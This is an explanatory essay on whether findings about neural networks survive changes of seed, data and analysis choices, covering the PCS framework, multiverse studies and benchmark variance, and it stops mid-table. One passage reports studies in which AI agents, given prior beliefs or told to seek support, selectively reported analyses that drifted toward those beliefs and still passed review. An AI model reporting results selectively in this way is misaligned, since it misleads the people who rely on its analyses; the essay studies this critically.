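# Stability as a test of scientific claims about neural networks

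## What does it mean for a finding to be stable?

Researchers train and measure neural networks and report, for example, that errors shrink predictably as models grow, that one training method beats another, that an ability appears only above a certain size, or that a network stores a certain concept in a certain place. Such a finding is stable if it stays acceptably consistent when researchers change a choice they could just as reasonably have made differently, such as the random numbers that start the training, the data or the method of analysis. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, made stability one of three principles of a general framework for data analysis, along with predictability and computability. They illustrated the framework, PCS, with genomics and neuroscience, but the stability requirement also applies to neural networks, where training the same design twice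 with different random numbers gives two different models.

For example, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) took language models that never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek, and trained them to do so. Accuracy on a Greek test hardly changed. For several weeks they blamed their training data, and they built five more data sets. Then they repeated one training run with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

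| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) | Greek share of the reasoning | Length of the reasoning (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10 | 1.00 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41 | 1.00 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3 | 1.00 | 152 |

Across three runs, accuracy ranged over 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or method Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, and five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. The language of the reasoning did not change, but its measure was at its maximum and had little room to vary, so the modest spread in length is better evidence of stability. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the random spread in accuracy. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming the true value is 4.4, they calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each method to reliably detect a difference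 of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, more than they could run in either case. One accuracy effect, a difference of 6.9 points between training recipes, still held because they had estimated it across 15 separately trained models.

Stability is a property of a particular finding rather than of the models, since the same three models give a stable result about language and an unstable one about accuracy.

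### Models, runs and claims

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have many billions of them. Training usually starts from random values. The training program feeds in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and after each batch adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model predicts the next token better. The loss measures how bad the predictions are, and the number of training tokens measures how much text went in. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training and at the end. A run is one complete training from one seed. When a run starts from scratch, the seed fixes all the initial parameters and the order of the text. In the Greek study, which started from existing models, the seed fixed only the starting values of a small set of added parameters and the order of the examples.

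Researchers test a trained model on downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule. They can also examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. For example, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to find out whether the activations carry some piece of information.

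Scientific claims about neural networks are of roughly four kinds. Some describe trends, above all scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss or performance to its size, data or computing power. Many compare two methods or two models. Others concern thresholds, such as emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. The rest describe internal structure, for example that a probe can read a concept from a certain layer, or that a certain circuit (a subset of the network's components) carries out a behaviour. Different things must stay constant for each kind of claim to be stable. A comparison may be stable enough if the same method or model wins every time, whereas a trend needs a nearly constant exponent if someone wants to extend it far beyond the measured range.

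People act on all of these findings. Developers use scaling laws to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text, the decision at issue in the dispute over DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law. Forecasters extend benchmark trends to estimate when models will reach some valuable or dangerous capability. Developers can also use probes as monitors that flag harmful requests or deceptive answers, but a monitor is of little use if its probe worked by luck on the examples it was tested on.

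How much stability a claim needs also depends on whether it concerns one trained model or a way of training models. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call the first the artifact and the second the procedure. They studied BERT, a Google language model that thousands of papers had examined, mostly through a few released checkpoints. They trained it 25 times with different seeds and measured, among other things, how closely its handling of pronouns followed the gender make-up of occupations. That correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, while accuracy on the same task stayed near 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. (Some of the spread came from a classifier trained on top of BERT, but BERT's own seed contributed a large part.) A researcher with a single checkpoint could have correctly measured almost no bias or a strong one, depending on the checkpoint. That measurement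 is what someone using the same checkpoint needs, but it is only one sample of what BERT's training produces.

### From two cultures to three principles

Statisticians knew long before modern language models that equally good models can support different conclusions. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% assumed a random process of a known form had produced their data, estimated its parameters and drew conclusions from the estimates. The other 2% treated the process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the minority, but he noted that good prediction does not settle which variables matter, because many models often have about the same error and imply different answers. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses to one incident tell conflicting stories.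 He had once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions that had about equal test error but each gave a different picture of the data.

Yu, also at Berkeley, met the same difficulty in brain imaging. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, describes models that predicted well how small volumes of the visual cortex responded to film clips. The scientific question, however, was which visual features drive each volume. The standard method selects a small subset of some 26,000 candidate features, but its selections were too unreliable to interpret. Yu argues that the length of a scan is a judgement call by the experimenter, who could have kept a volunteer in the scanner for ten minutes more or less than two hours, so a conclusion ought to survive the loss of a small share of the data. A selection rule that rewarded stable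 estimates cut the number of features by 60% and reduced predictive performance by 1.3%. Yu concluded that stability under reasonable changes to data and model is a minimum requirement for reproducibility.

The 2013 paper dealt mainly with model fitting. In a paper circulated from 2019 and published in 2020, Yu and Kumbier extended the demand for stability to every decision from framing the question to interpreting the results, and added two other principles.

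Predictability checks models against reality by requiring them to predict data that wasn't used to fit them. Analysts set aside the models that fail before interpreting the rest. Computability requires that an analysis be feasible with the available computing power. This also limits tests of stability, since most of them involve running the analysis again. A result meets the third principle, stability, if another researcher who made different but appropriate decisions would reach a similar conclusion. Together, predictability and stability answer Breiman's difficulty by having analysts interpret only what the models that predict well have in common.

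Whether a finding counts as stable depends heavily on which perturbations, or deliberate changes, count as "appropriate". Yu and Kumbier use the word for changes that an analyst can justify from knowledge of the subject and of how the data came about. They concede that the choice is subjective. This is a weakness, since an analyst who wants a stable result can pick gentle perturbations. Their remedy is to have analysts document each choice and defend it in public, which at least lets readers see and dispute it.

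Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, say the framework was motivated by the replication crisis of the early 2010s, when the companies Amgen and Bayer could replicate only 11–25% of the major findings they checked in preclinical cancer research. They present PCS as a union of Breiman's two cultures that takes prediction and computation from machine learning and greatly broadens the statistician's concern with variation between samples. They also call it common sense, like combining the opinions of several good doctors about a serious illness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of neural networks, also includes stability among the dimensions for evaluating a finding. It proposes measuring stability by the average agreement between the features or circuits that a method finds under different seeds.

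### Reproducibility, replication, significance and robustness

Several established terms are close in meaning to stability. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data.

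A result can be perfectly reproducible but unstable. Anyone who repeats the Greek training with seed 43 on the same equipment should get an accuracy close to 68.7% again, but will learn nothing from it about seeds 42 and 44. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on language models and time-series data, documents its random choices in detail, including the base seed of 42 used for every main training run, which helps others repeat the calculation. But it reports only one training run per configuration and notes that its confidence intervals do not describe variation across training runs.

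Replication by another team usually changes the seed, data, code and people all at once, so if the result doesn't hold, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. A stability analysis can change one thing at a time, and the original team can do it before publication. However, it is less likely than independent replication to reveal a bug in the original team's code, because the same bug will be present in every run.

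A significance test accounts only for the sources of chance that the analyst builds into it. A benchmark the size of the Greek one has a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, which comes from the choice of its 1,000 questions. Papers usually report this error, but it doesn't include the variation between runs. Leaving out a source of variation can change a study's conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing BERT's gender bias with pronoun-swapped text, one that used the text throughout training and one that used it only in a short final stage. The first gave the lower bias correlation, 0.19 against 0.26. They tested the difference with a form of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement and repeating the analysis. Their p-value was the share of resamples in which the difference reversed. It was 0.005 when they resampled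 only the seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test. When they resampled both, as they should, it was 0.132, and the difference was no longer significant.

Yu and Kumbier also object that p-values depend on an assumed probability model of how the data arose, and that practitioners often make little attempt to justify that model.

Statisticians traditionally call a method robust if it performs well across a range of probability distributions. The median is robust in this sense because a few extreme values hardly change it, even when they change the mean a lot. Yu and Kumbier use "stability" to cover a wider range of changes, including how the analyst cleans the data and which algorithm they run on it. The distinction is not sharp, though. Yu counted robust statistics among the forerunners of stability in a 2013 paper, and people in machine learning often use the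 two words as synonyms.

### Seeds, data and analysis choices

Three groups of changes can move a finding about a neural network without anybody having made a mistake.

Seeds are the clearest case. Nobody has a reason to prefer seed 42 to seed 43, so a claim about a training method that holds for only one of them is hardly a claim about the method. Breiman's 32 pictures have a close counterpart in language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started from one BERT checkpoint and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions that depend on who did what to whom (for example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored from 0% to 66%. By contrast, *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers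 ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions.

Single runs are still common, mostly because training is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of a preliminary training stage on artificial data, used one run per configuration in its main experiments. When the researchers added two seeds for one configuration, the effect kept its sign in every category of downstream task, but on a grammar benchmark it moved from −0.3 to +0.9.

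Variation in data can come from the training text, the rules for cleaning it and the test questions. Rewolinski and Yu had students in a graduate course clean the same medical data set, with guidance from a clinician. The students made widely different choices about missing and inconsistent entries, and the resulting models differed in predictive performance about as much as models did when the data were resampled at random. An early comparison by Kirouane and Petrocheilos used an easier mix of test questions in English than in Greek. Their model scored 17.5 points lower in Greek, which seemed to show that it reasons better in English. On identical questions, with the language of the answer held fixed, the gap shrank to a statistically negligible 1.4 points. The mismatched questions were a flaw in the comparison rather than an equally reasonable choice of test data, but the flaw only showed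 up when the test data changed.

Analysis choices are the decisions that come after training, such as the metric, the fitted formula or which runs to exclude. A multiverse analysis repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of these choices and reports all the results. Analysis choices can mislead even when every model gives the same result. All twelve fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked had lost about 3 points on commonsense questions, which looked like a clear case of forgetting old skills while learning new ones. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answers, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. More runs scored in the original way would probably still have shown the loss.

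## How is a stability analysis carried out?

Retraining a model with a new seed and comparing the scores is a small stability analysis. Yu and Kumbier give a general notation for such analyses, in which researchers must state exactly what they measure and what they vary.

### Targets, perturbations and metrics

The stability target is the quantity or conclusion whose change the researchers want to measure. Yu and Kumbier write it as T(D, λ) because it depends on the data D and on the model or algorithm λ that analysts apply to them. The target can be a list of selected features, a map of the pixels that most influenced an image classifier, or a single number such as the exponent of a scaling law.

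Researchers then choose two sets of perturbations. The set **D** holds alternative versions of the data, such as resampled copies, copies cleaned under other rules or data from another source. The set Λ (capital lambda) holds alternative models and algorithms. For neural networks it can include other architectures, and also repeated runs of the same training with different seeds. Computing the target for every pairing gives the stability target distribution:

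{ T(D, λ) : D ∈ **D**, λ ∈ Λ }

Ten versions of the data and five models give 50 values. A stability metric s then summarizes these values, for example as the range of an exponent or the share of data versions in which the model selects a given feature. If the values come from different kinds of model or different scoring rules, the analyst may first have to put them on a common scale.

The experiment in which students cleaned the same medical data has this structure. Rewolinski and Yu used the records of more than 43,000 children with head injuries. They fixed λ as a published rule for deciding which children need a CT scan. The target was the rule's false negative rate, which is how often it misses a serious injury. **D** contained 19 versions of the records, one from each student who agreed to share a cleaned copy. Some students kept fewer than a fifth of the variables, and others dropped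 nearly a third of the patients. The false negative rate ranged from 0.05% to 0.38% across the versions, although the rule and the raw records were the same throughout.

### The four steps

In Yu and Kumbier's procedure, researchers first formulate the problem. They translate their question into something they can compute, and choose the target, the perturbations, a measure of prediction error and the stability metric. They also write down why each choice suits the question. Choosing the stability metric this early removes one opportunity to pick the most flattering summary later.

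The next step is to discard models that predict badly. If ℓ(λ) is the prediction error of model λ on data that it was not fitted to, and τ (tau) is the largest error the researchers will accept, the surviving models are:

Λ* = { λ ∈ Λ : ℓ(λ) < τ }

Researchers can keep every model that reaches a baseline the field already accepts, only the few best models, or all models that come close to the best.

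Before testing stability, researchers screen out models that predict badly. Such models have probably failed to capture the thing under study, so conclusions drawn from them deserve little weight. Poor models that disagree with the good ones make a sound finding look fragile. Poor models can also be perfectly stable, since a classifier that gives the same answer to every input will do so under every seed.

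Screening needs care when the finding is about performance. If a new training method makes one run in five collapse, an analyst who discards every run below some accuracy will remove the evidence that the method is unreliable. The screen must therefore use a criterion other than the outcome in dispute, such as whether the baseline models, trained without the new method, match other groups' published accuracy.

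In the third step, the researchers compute the target for every surviving model on every version of the data. This usually takes most of the computing time. They also have to decide how to combine the results. Requiring a finding to hold under every perturbation, rather than just one, gives fewer false positives but rejects more true findings. In a 2025 lecture, Yu suggested that early in a project, researchers keep every finding that any of the screened models produces, and that later they keep only the findings that all or most of the models produce.

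The last step is to report the distribution, as a picture or as a summary such as its 10th and 90th percentiles. Yu and Kumbier give the example of a model that predicts a 10% return on an investment. How much to trust that figure depends on whether similar investments returned between 8% and 12%, or between −20% and 40%.

### Perturbation intervals and confidence intervals

The range between those two percentiles is a perturbation interval. If the analyst uses a single method and perturbs the data only by bootstrap resampling, it is the same as a traditional bootstrap confidence interval. In general, though, the two have different meanings. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided that the assumed probability model is right. A perturbation interval describes how far the result moves across a stated list of alternative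 analyses. The interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile covers the middle 80% of those analyses, but this does not mean there is an 80% chance that the truth lies inside, since all the analyses may share a flaw. Adding a drastic perturbation to the list tends to widen the interval, while adding a dozen near-copies of the standard analysis will narrow it.

Yu and Kumbier use the same components to build a form of hypothesis test. Researchers generate data that satisfy the null hypothesis, for example by running a simulation without the claimed effect, and analyze them in the same way as the real data. They then compare the perturbation intervals from the generated and real data. This avoids very small p-values, which Yu and Kumbier distrust because there are rarely enough data to support them.

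If the target proves unstable, a researcher will naturally look for a version of the claim that holds, perhaps for a narrower population or on another metric. With enough versions to try, one will probably look stable by luck, just as when someone tests twenty useless drugs at the 5% level, at least one will more likely than not appear to work. Yu and Kumbier therefore suggest searching for stable targets in the training data and evaluating those targets on held-out data. Sometimes researchers will need to collect new data before they define a new target.

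### Later changes to the framework

In a 2024 textbook, Yu and Rebecca Barter broadened predictability into a general reality check, since many steps of a project have no outcome to predict. An analyst who finds clusters in unlabelled data can check whether the same clusters appear in held-out data. Rewolinski and Yu's 2025 workflow builds on the book and has six stages, from formulating the problem to communicating the results. Its stability checks can even include redrawing a chart in another format. Where the application allows it, analysts combine the predictions of several models that passed the screen instead of relying on one. An analyst who consults a chatbot should put the same question to several chatbots and reword it to see whether the answer changes.

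Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, turned perturbation intervals into prediction intervals with a known error rate. They screen a set of algorithms on held-out data, train the survivors on 1,000 bootstrap copies of the data and collect all the resulting predictions for each new case. For a 90% interval they take the median m of the predictions and the 5th and 95th percentiles, a and b. They then stretch the interval by a factor γ (gamma):

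[ m − γ(m − a), m + γ(b − m) ]

They set γ so that intervals built in nearly the same way contain the true answer for at least 90% of the cases they already have. In an invented example, the median predicted price of a house is $300,000 and the percentiles are $280,000 and $330,000. Multiplying each percentile's distance from the median by a γ of 1.5 gives an interval from $270,000 to $345,000. This widens the interval more where the models disagree more. On 17 data sets, the intervals reached the 90% target and were on average 5% to 20% narrower than those of three established methods.

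The experiments also support screening. On four of the data sets, intervals grew wider as Agarwal and colleagues let in worse algorithms.

However, this work is less useful for scientific findings. Setting γ requires known answers, which exist for house prices but not for the effects of training techniques. Agarwal and colleagues also chose to keep only the best algorithm for each data set, because that gave the narrowest intervals. This makes sense for prediction, but it hides any disagreement between good algorithms, which was Breiman's original worry. They leave data cleaning, the source of the students' disagreement, to future work.

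Retraining a neural network on many bootstrap copies of the data takes a long time. A faster alternative is to train one network and create perturbed copies by adding random noise to its weights. In a test on a standard set of images, this cut the computing time from 350 minutes to 3 but made the method's lists of candidate labels about 14% longer. The noisy copies all come from one training run, so they are not a substitute for networks trained with new seeds.

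### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Some researchers claim that a new training technique improves accuracy. They train models with and without it on two data sets, A and B, with four seeds each, which takes 16 runs. They score every model with three metrics. Strict accuracy requires an exact match with the reference answer, lenient accuracy ignores formatting, and balanced accuracy gives every topic equal weight. The target is the accuracy with the technique minus the accuracy without it, in percentage points. All the baseline models match other groups' published accuracy, so they pass the screen. That leaves 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 cells, one for each combination of seed, data set and metric.

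| Data set | Metric | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict | +3.1 | +2.7 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +3.0 |
| A | Lenient | +2.1 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| A | Balanced | +2.6 | +2.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| B | Strict | −0.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| B | Lenient | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| B | Balanced | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 |

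The effect is positive in 13 of the 24 cells, or 54%. The perturbation interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from −1.4 to +2.9 points, and the overall mean is +0.75. Going by these figures alone, the technique hardly seems to matter. The mean effect by factor is more informative:

| Factor | Mean effect at each setting | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | +0.8, +0.4, +1.2, +0.6 | 0.8 |
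| Metric | strict +1.25, lenient +0.25, balanced +0.75 | 1.0 |
| Data set | A +2.5, B −1.0 | 3.5 |

The technique helps on data set A and hurts on data set B. All 12 cells for A are positive and 11 of the 12 for B are negative, so changing the seed almost never changes the sign. The overall mean of +0.75 describes neither data set. If the researchers had tested only on A, they would have reported an effect that was stable across four seeds and three metrics, which is true for A but not for B.

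If the researchers now want to claim that the technique improves accuracy on data like A, they need to test that claim on a third data set. They can't use the table to confirm it, because they arrived at the claim by looking at the table. They should also state in advance why they expect the third data set to behave like A.

The 24 cells are also not independent experiments, because the three metrics score models from the same eight pairs of runs. Four seeds may be too few to detect a small effect. Adding a metric takes almost no extra work, whereas adding a seed takes four more training runs, so it is tempting to pad a stability analysis with perturbations that are easy to run.

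### Multiverse analyses and many analysts

Multiverse analysis also has at its core the crossing of every option with every other, as in the table. Psychologists developed it to deal with arbitrary decisions in preparing data, such as which participants to exclude. Yu and Kumbier reached their stability principle independently but note that it leads to the same style of analysis. PCS differs mainly by adding the screen for prediction and extending the perturbations to the whole project, whereas a multiverse analysis usually takes the question and the raw data as given.

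How fragile a finding looks in a multiverse analysis depends heavily on which results must match the original. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) re-analysed an earlier study under 3,072 combinations of choices. Only six of them (0.2%) matched the original result on all four outcomes, which is a strict test because one changed outcome is enough to fail it. About 20% matched on the communication outcomes alone.

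In other cases, an effect's direction is stable but its size is not. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) includes a multiverse analysis of a study that used machine learning to classify text, with several language models among the options. The choice of algorithm affected the results far more than the other decisions did, but the direction of the effects largely agreed with the original study.

A multiverse contains only the options that its designers thought of. Many-analyst studies widen the range of options by giving the same data and question to many teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and their estimates, expressed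 as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant difference. Neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor their ratings of each other's work explained much of the spread.

The full range makes this result look less stable than it is. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the 29 estimates are 1.03 and 1.53, and 27 of the estimates are above 1. The two largest are very imprecise, and one has a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. So the direction of the effect was fairly stable, but whether it was judged "significant" varied.

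In a many-analyst study, each team makes many choices at once, which makes it hard to trace a difference in results to any one of them. When one team leader suspected that some teams had found no effect because they controlled for a player's league and club, the organisers had to ask ten teams to rerun their models without those variables. Such studies can also be slow, and this one took about 20 months.

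### Who decides which perturbations are reasonable?

Every number in a stability analysis depends on which perturbations the researchers choose. In the invented example, 54% of the cells were positive, but the researchers could also have defended designs that gave higher figures. Adding another data set that behaved just like A would have raised the figure to 69% (25 of 36 cells), and leaving out B would have raised it to 100%.

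Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice is subjective, but reply that conventional statistics has the same problem, because a probability model is also a human choice. Their remedy is public documentation, in a notebook that combines runnable code with written reasons. The notebook covers the project's question, data collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation. In the 2025 lecture, Yu called the framework "necessarily vague", because people who know the subject have to decide what counts as reasonable in it.

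Public documentation guards well against careless or hidden choices but less well against selective ones. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite prior beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but by the end their reported effects had moved apart in the direction of their beliefs, even on data in which the researchers had randomly broken any link between immigration and attitudes. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and in a sample of 40 reports, 78% were approved by most of the human experts who checked them. The choices in most reports were defensible, but the reviewers saw only one of each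 agent's 100 models.

Documentation would help here if it included the 99 other models. Miao and colleagues go further by proposing the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents carry out and log many analyses. They applied it to an earlier study in which 42 human teams examined the immigration question, and found that 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution. Either the teams selected their results to some degree, or the agents explored a narrower range of analyses than people do.

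Agents make this kind of check quick and cheap, but somebody still has to choose and instruct them. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 agent analyses on three data sets, including the red-card data. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and 3,303 of them passed an audit. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible and others to search hard for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set, and the audit did not remove this difference. Replacing one language model with another also changed the results. An m-value therefore depends on the prompt and the model used. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data, which extends Yu and Kumbier's remedy to the agents' instructions.

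As another safeguard, researchers could fix the list of perturbations before seeing any results. Rewolinski and Yu are wary of registering whole studies in advance, because it can keep researchers from noticing things they did not expect. They prefer open exploration, followed by strong evidence of stability before anyone draws a conclusion. But researchers can explore freely and still fix the list before the final test, and they could even let a sceptic write it.

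## How much changes when only the seed changes?

Changing the seed almost never changed the sign of the effect in the invented example, but it moved accuracy by 7.7 points in the Greek study. In experiments that retrain real models with different seeds, average scores on large benchmarks often change by less than a point, while individual answers, scores on small benchmarks and behaviour on unfamiliar data change much more.

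### How a seed affects training

A training program uses a fixed rule to turn the seed into the random numbers that determine the initial parameters and the order of the text. The code behind *PolyPythias* shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

Two runs with the same seed can still produce different models because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It computes 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it computes 1,000 + 8 and gets 1,010. Researchers train models on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each long sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order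 in which the units' results are combined can vary from run to run.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine returns the same result every time, from bitwise reproducibility, where different machines return identical bits. Software settings can enforce determinism on one type of GPU. But *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but give very different predictions.

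Rounding errors are tiny, but training can amplify them. Summers and Dinneen showed in 2021 that changing a single bit in the initial parameters makes predictions differ as much as changing the seed does. Jordan confirmed this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), though the result depended on the length of training. Morin and Willetts fixed every seed in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) and still got different image classifiers. According to a later summary in *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022), the GPUs accounted for about 74% of the variation in test accuracy. Rerunning the Greek training with seed 43 is therefore certain to reproduce its 68.7% only if the software also fixes the order of every calculation.

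This sensitivity may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the initial parameters or the data order matters more. If almost any small change leads training to a different result, fixing one of them will not remove much of the variation. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters still varied substantially when the researchers fixed the data and changed only the initial parameters.

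### Fifty training runs

*PolyPythias* extends Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (2023) included one copy of each model because training with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* covers five small sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and adds nine runs to the existing one at each size. All 50 runs used the same code, settings and English dataset of about 300 billion tokens. The researchers saved 154 checkpoints per run.

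They tested the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On four, every model did about as well as random guessing, so those benchmarks provide little evidence about stability. On the other four, runs of the same model size had similar accuracy, and larger models did better.

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, the only runs more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs at their size on any benchmark. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. Someone who had trained only seed 3 would have underestimated what that design can do. In both runs, statistics of the parameters, such as their average size and spread, became unusual long before accuracy fell. However, the researchers could reliably predict a run's final accuracy only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps,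 which is too late to save much computing time. Both failures occurred at the largest size studied, and the study cannot show whether they become more common in larger models.

The researchers also trained probes to read seven kinds of information from the activations, including parts of speech, the names of people and places, and sentiment. The probes' scores followed similar paths across seeds. They began to rise around step 1,000, and most levelled off around step 10,000. The paths were also similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. So how much information a probe can read, and when it becomes readable, are fairly stable. These results don't show whether two runs store the information in the same way, because the researchers compared the directions that the probes used only between successive checkpoints of one run.

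Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds. The researchers suspect the cause is small or poorly written benchmarks rather than real differences between the models.

### Similar scores from different answers

Although their average accuracy was similar, the models often disagreed about individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ (kappa), which allows for the fact that two models will sometimes agree by chance:

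κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ between the first run and the others settled at about 0.5. If every question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%. A κ of 0.5 then means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions, since (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5.

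Here is an invented example with 1,000 such questions:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 450 | 150 |
| Model A wrong | 150 | 250 |

Both models score 60% on the 1,000 questions, but each is right on 150 that the other gets wrong. They are both right on 450 and both wrong on 250. If they choose the same wrong option on 175 of those 250, they agree on 625 questions in total and κ is 0.5.

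Agreement was higher early in training, with κ at about 0.7 around step 1,000. The researchers suspect the models were all falling back on the same wrong answers.

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. Mean accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To find out whether the highest-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

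The errors on different images were almost independent. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If the errors were independent, 22.0% of the runs would get both right, and 21.8% did. Each run therefore behaves like a series of coin flips with a different bias for each image. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong and n is the number of images, the variance of the test score is:

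(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

On this view, much of the variation between seeds is harmless. Someone who wants a good classifier can train once, because searching for a lucky seed only fits the test set. The variation still matters when a researcher compares two methods using one run each, because the measured difference includes the luck of both runs.

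### Equal scores and different behaviour elsewhere

Jordan found two exceptions. One was fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on a small data set, where the standard deviation of true quality was about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller version. The other was testing on data unlike the training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 on sketches.

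D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had already documented this second exception in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. Such models may behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure favours one over another. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers differing only in seed. Mean accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

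Medical models had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease from images of the retina. The models varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

In a language experiment, researchers trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The correlation between the models' treatment of pronouns and the gender make-up of occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The strength of this correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a stronger gender association was not needed for better performance.

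All 100 models would pass the prediction screen in PCS, so the screen would not reveal that they differ in bias. A stability analysis would detect the difference only if it tested the stability of the bias itself.

Famous checkpoints can be unusual as well. Sellam and colleagues compared Google's original BERT with 25 copies they had trained themselves. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the copies, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training set-up may account for part of this.

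### How far do benchmark scores move?

For larger models, the best measurements of seed variation come from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the initial parameters and keeping the data order the same. The table compares the standard deviation across seeds with the standard error from the choice of questions (their 95% margin divided by 1.96). Both are averages over checkpoints.

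| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from questions |
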